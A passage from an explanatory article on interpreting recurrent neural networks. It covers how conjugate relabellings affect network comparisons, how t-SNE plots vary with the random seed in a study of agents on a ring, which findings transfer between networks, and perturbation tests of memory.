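so updating and then relabelling gives the same result as relabelling and then updating. Mathematicians call such systems conjugate. Many relabellings stretch the state space unevenly, and no rotation can undo that. When Godara and colleagues relabelled simple systems that shrink towards a fixed point, the distance rose from zero to between 0.5 and 0.8, although the underlying dynamics had not changed. The error can also go the other way. A system that shifts an endless sequence of two symbols and one that shifts three symbols can have perfectly matching linear descriptions, yet four sequences repeat every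 two steps in the first and nine do in the second, so no relabelling connects them.

Their alternative searches only among relabellings, but the user has to supply a family of candidates, and in their tests the family always contained the right one. Conjugacy can also count two networks as equivalent when their memory differs. A network that halves its value at each step is conjugate to one that keeps 80% of it, since raising each value's size to the power 0.32 turns the first into the second. After four steps, the first has kept 6% of its starting value and the second 41%.

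### Pictures that change with the random seed

Researchers often plot hidden states in two dimensions and look for clusters. In *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning*, Schlegel, Tkachuk and colleagues (2026) did this for agents on a ring of ten positions. Only one position gives a distinctive signal, so an agent has to remember how far it has moved from there. The study compared two ways of feeding the last action into the network. An additive cell adds a vector for the action to its other inputs before applying the nonlinearity. A multiplicative cell uses a separate weight matrix for each action, so the same move can change different states in different ways.

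After training, Schlegel and colleagues recorded 1,000 steps of hidden states and plotted them with t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. They plotted both cells using the seed with which the additive cell performed best, and again using each cell's own median seed. The additive cell's states partly separated by position with its best seed but not with its median seed, while the multiplicative cell's plots looked similar for both seeds. Someone who had plotted only the additive cell's best run would have overestimated how well such cells usually represent position.

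The seeds also differed in how well the additive cell learned, so the differences between their plots do not show that equally good networks store position differently. A plot without clusters is weak evidence that position information is missing, because t-SNE does not search for the direction that separates the positions. Training a separate position probe on each of the 50 runs would show how much the stored information varies and whether it correlates with prediction error. This test should balance the previous action across positions, because the additive cell's states separated strongly by action.

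### What to expect in another network

Some kinds of findings carry over from one network to another better than others. The table covers the case where the second network was trained similarly and performs the same task well.

| Finding in the first network | Expectation for the second |
|---|---|
| The complete state distinguishes two conditions that need different outputs after identical inputs | Certain, if the network gives those outputs |
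| Unit 12 carries the variable | None, because the numbering of units is arbitrary |
| One direction carries the variable | A new probe is needed, and several directions may share the work |
| The memory rests at fixed points | Likely on simple memory tasks, but worth checking |
| The state holds information that the task does not require | Uncertain until tested |

It is more reasonable to look for the same *kind* of unit across networks than for the same unit. Taufeeque and colleagues, for example, found planning channels in four further Sokoban networks. Comparing several training runs can show what recurs. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks trained on one task developed several internal structures, but in most runs the group of units that produced the slow theta rhythm stayed relatively independent of the others.

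A snapshot comparison is enough for a question about one network at one moment, such as whether its state distinguishes "left" from "right" at step 6, or which direction to edit at that step. To claim that a memory will last, that it will survive a disturbance, or that two networks work in the same way, a researcher needs evidence about how the state changes. In an artificial network, this evidence can be easy to get by altering the state slightly, letting the network run on and measuring what remains of the change. If the researcher adds 0.1 to the state of each of the one-unit networks at step 1, the holding network is still 0.1 away from its original course at step 4, while the halving network is only 0.0125 away.
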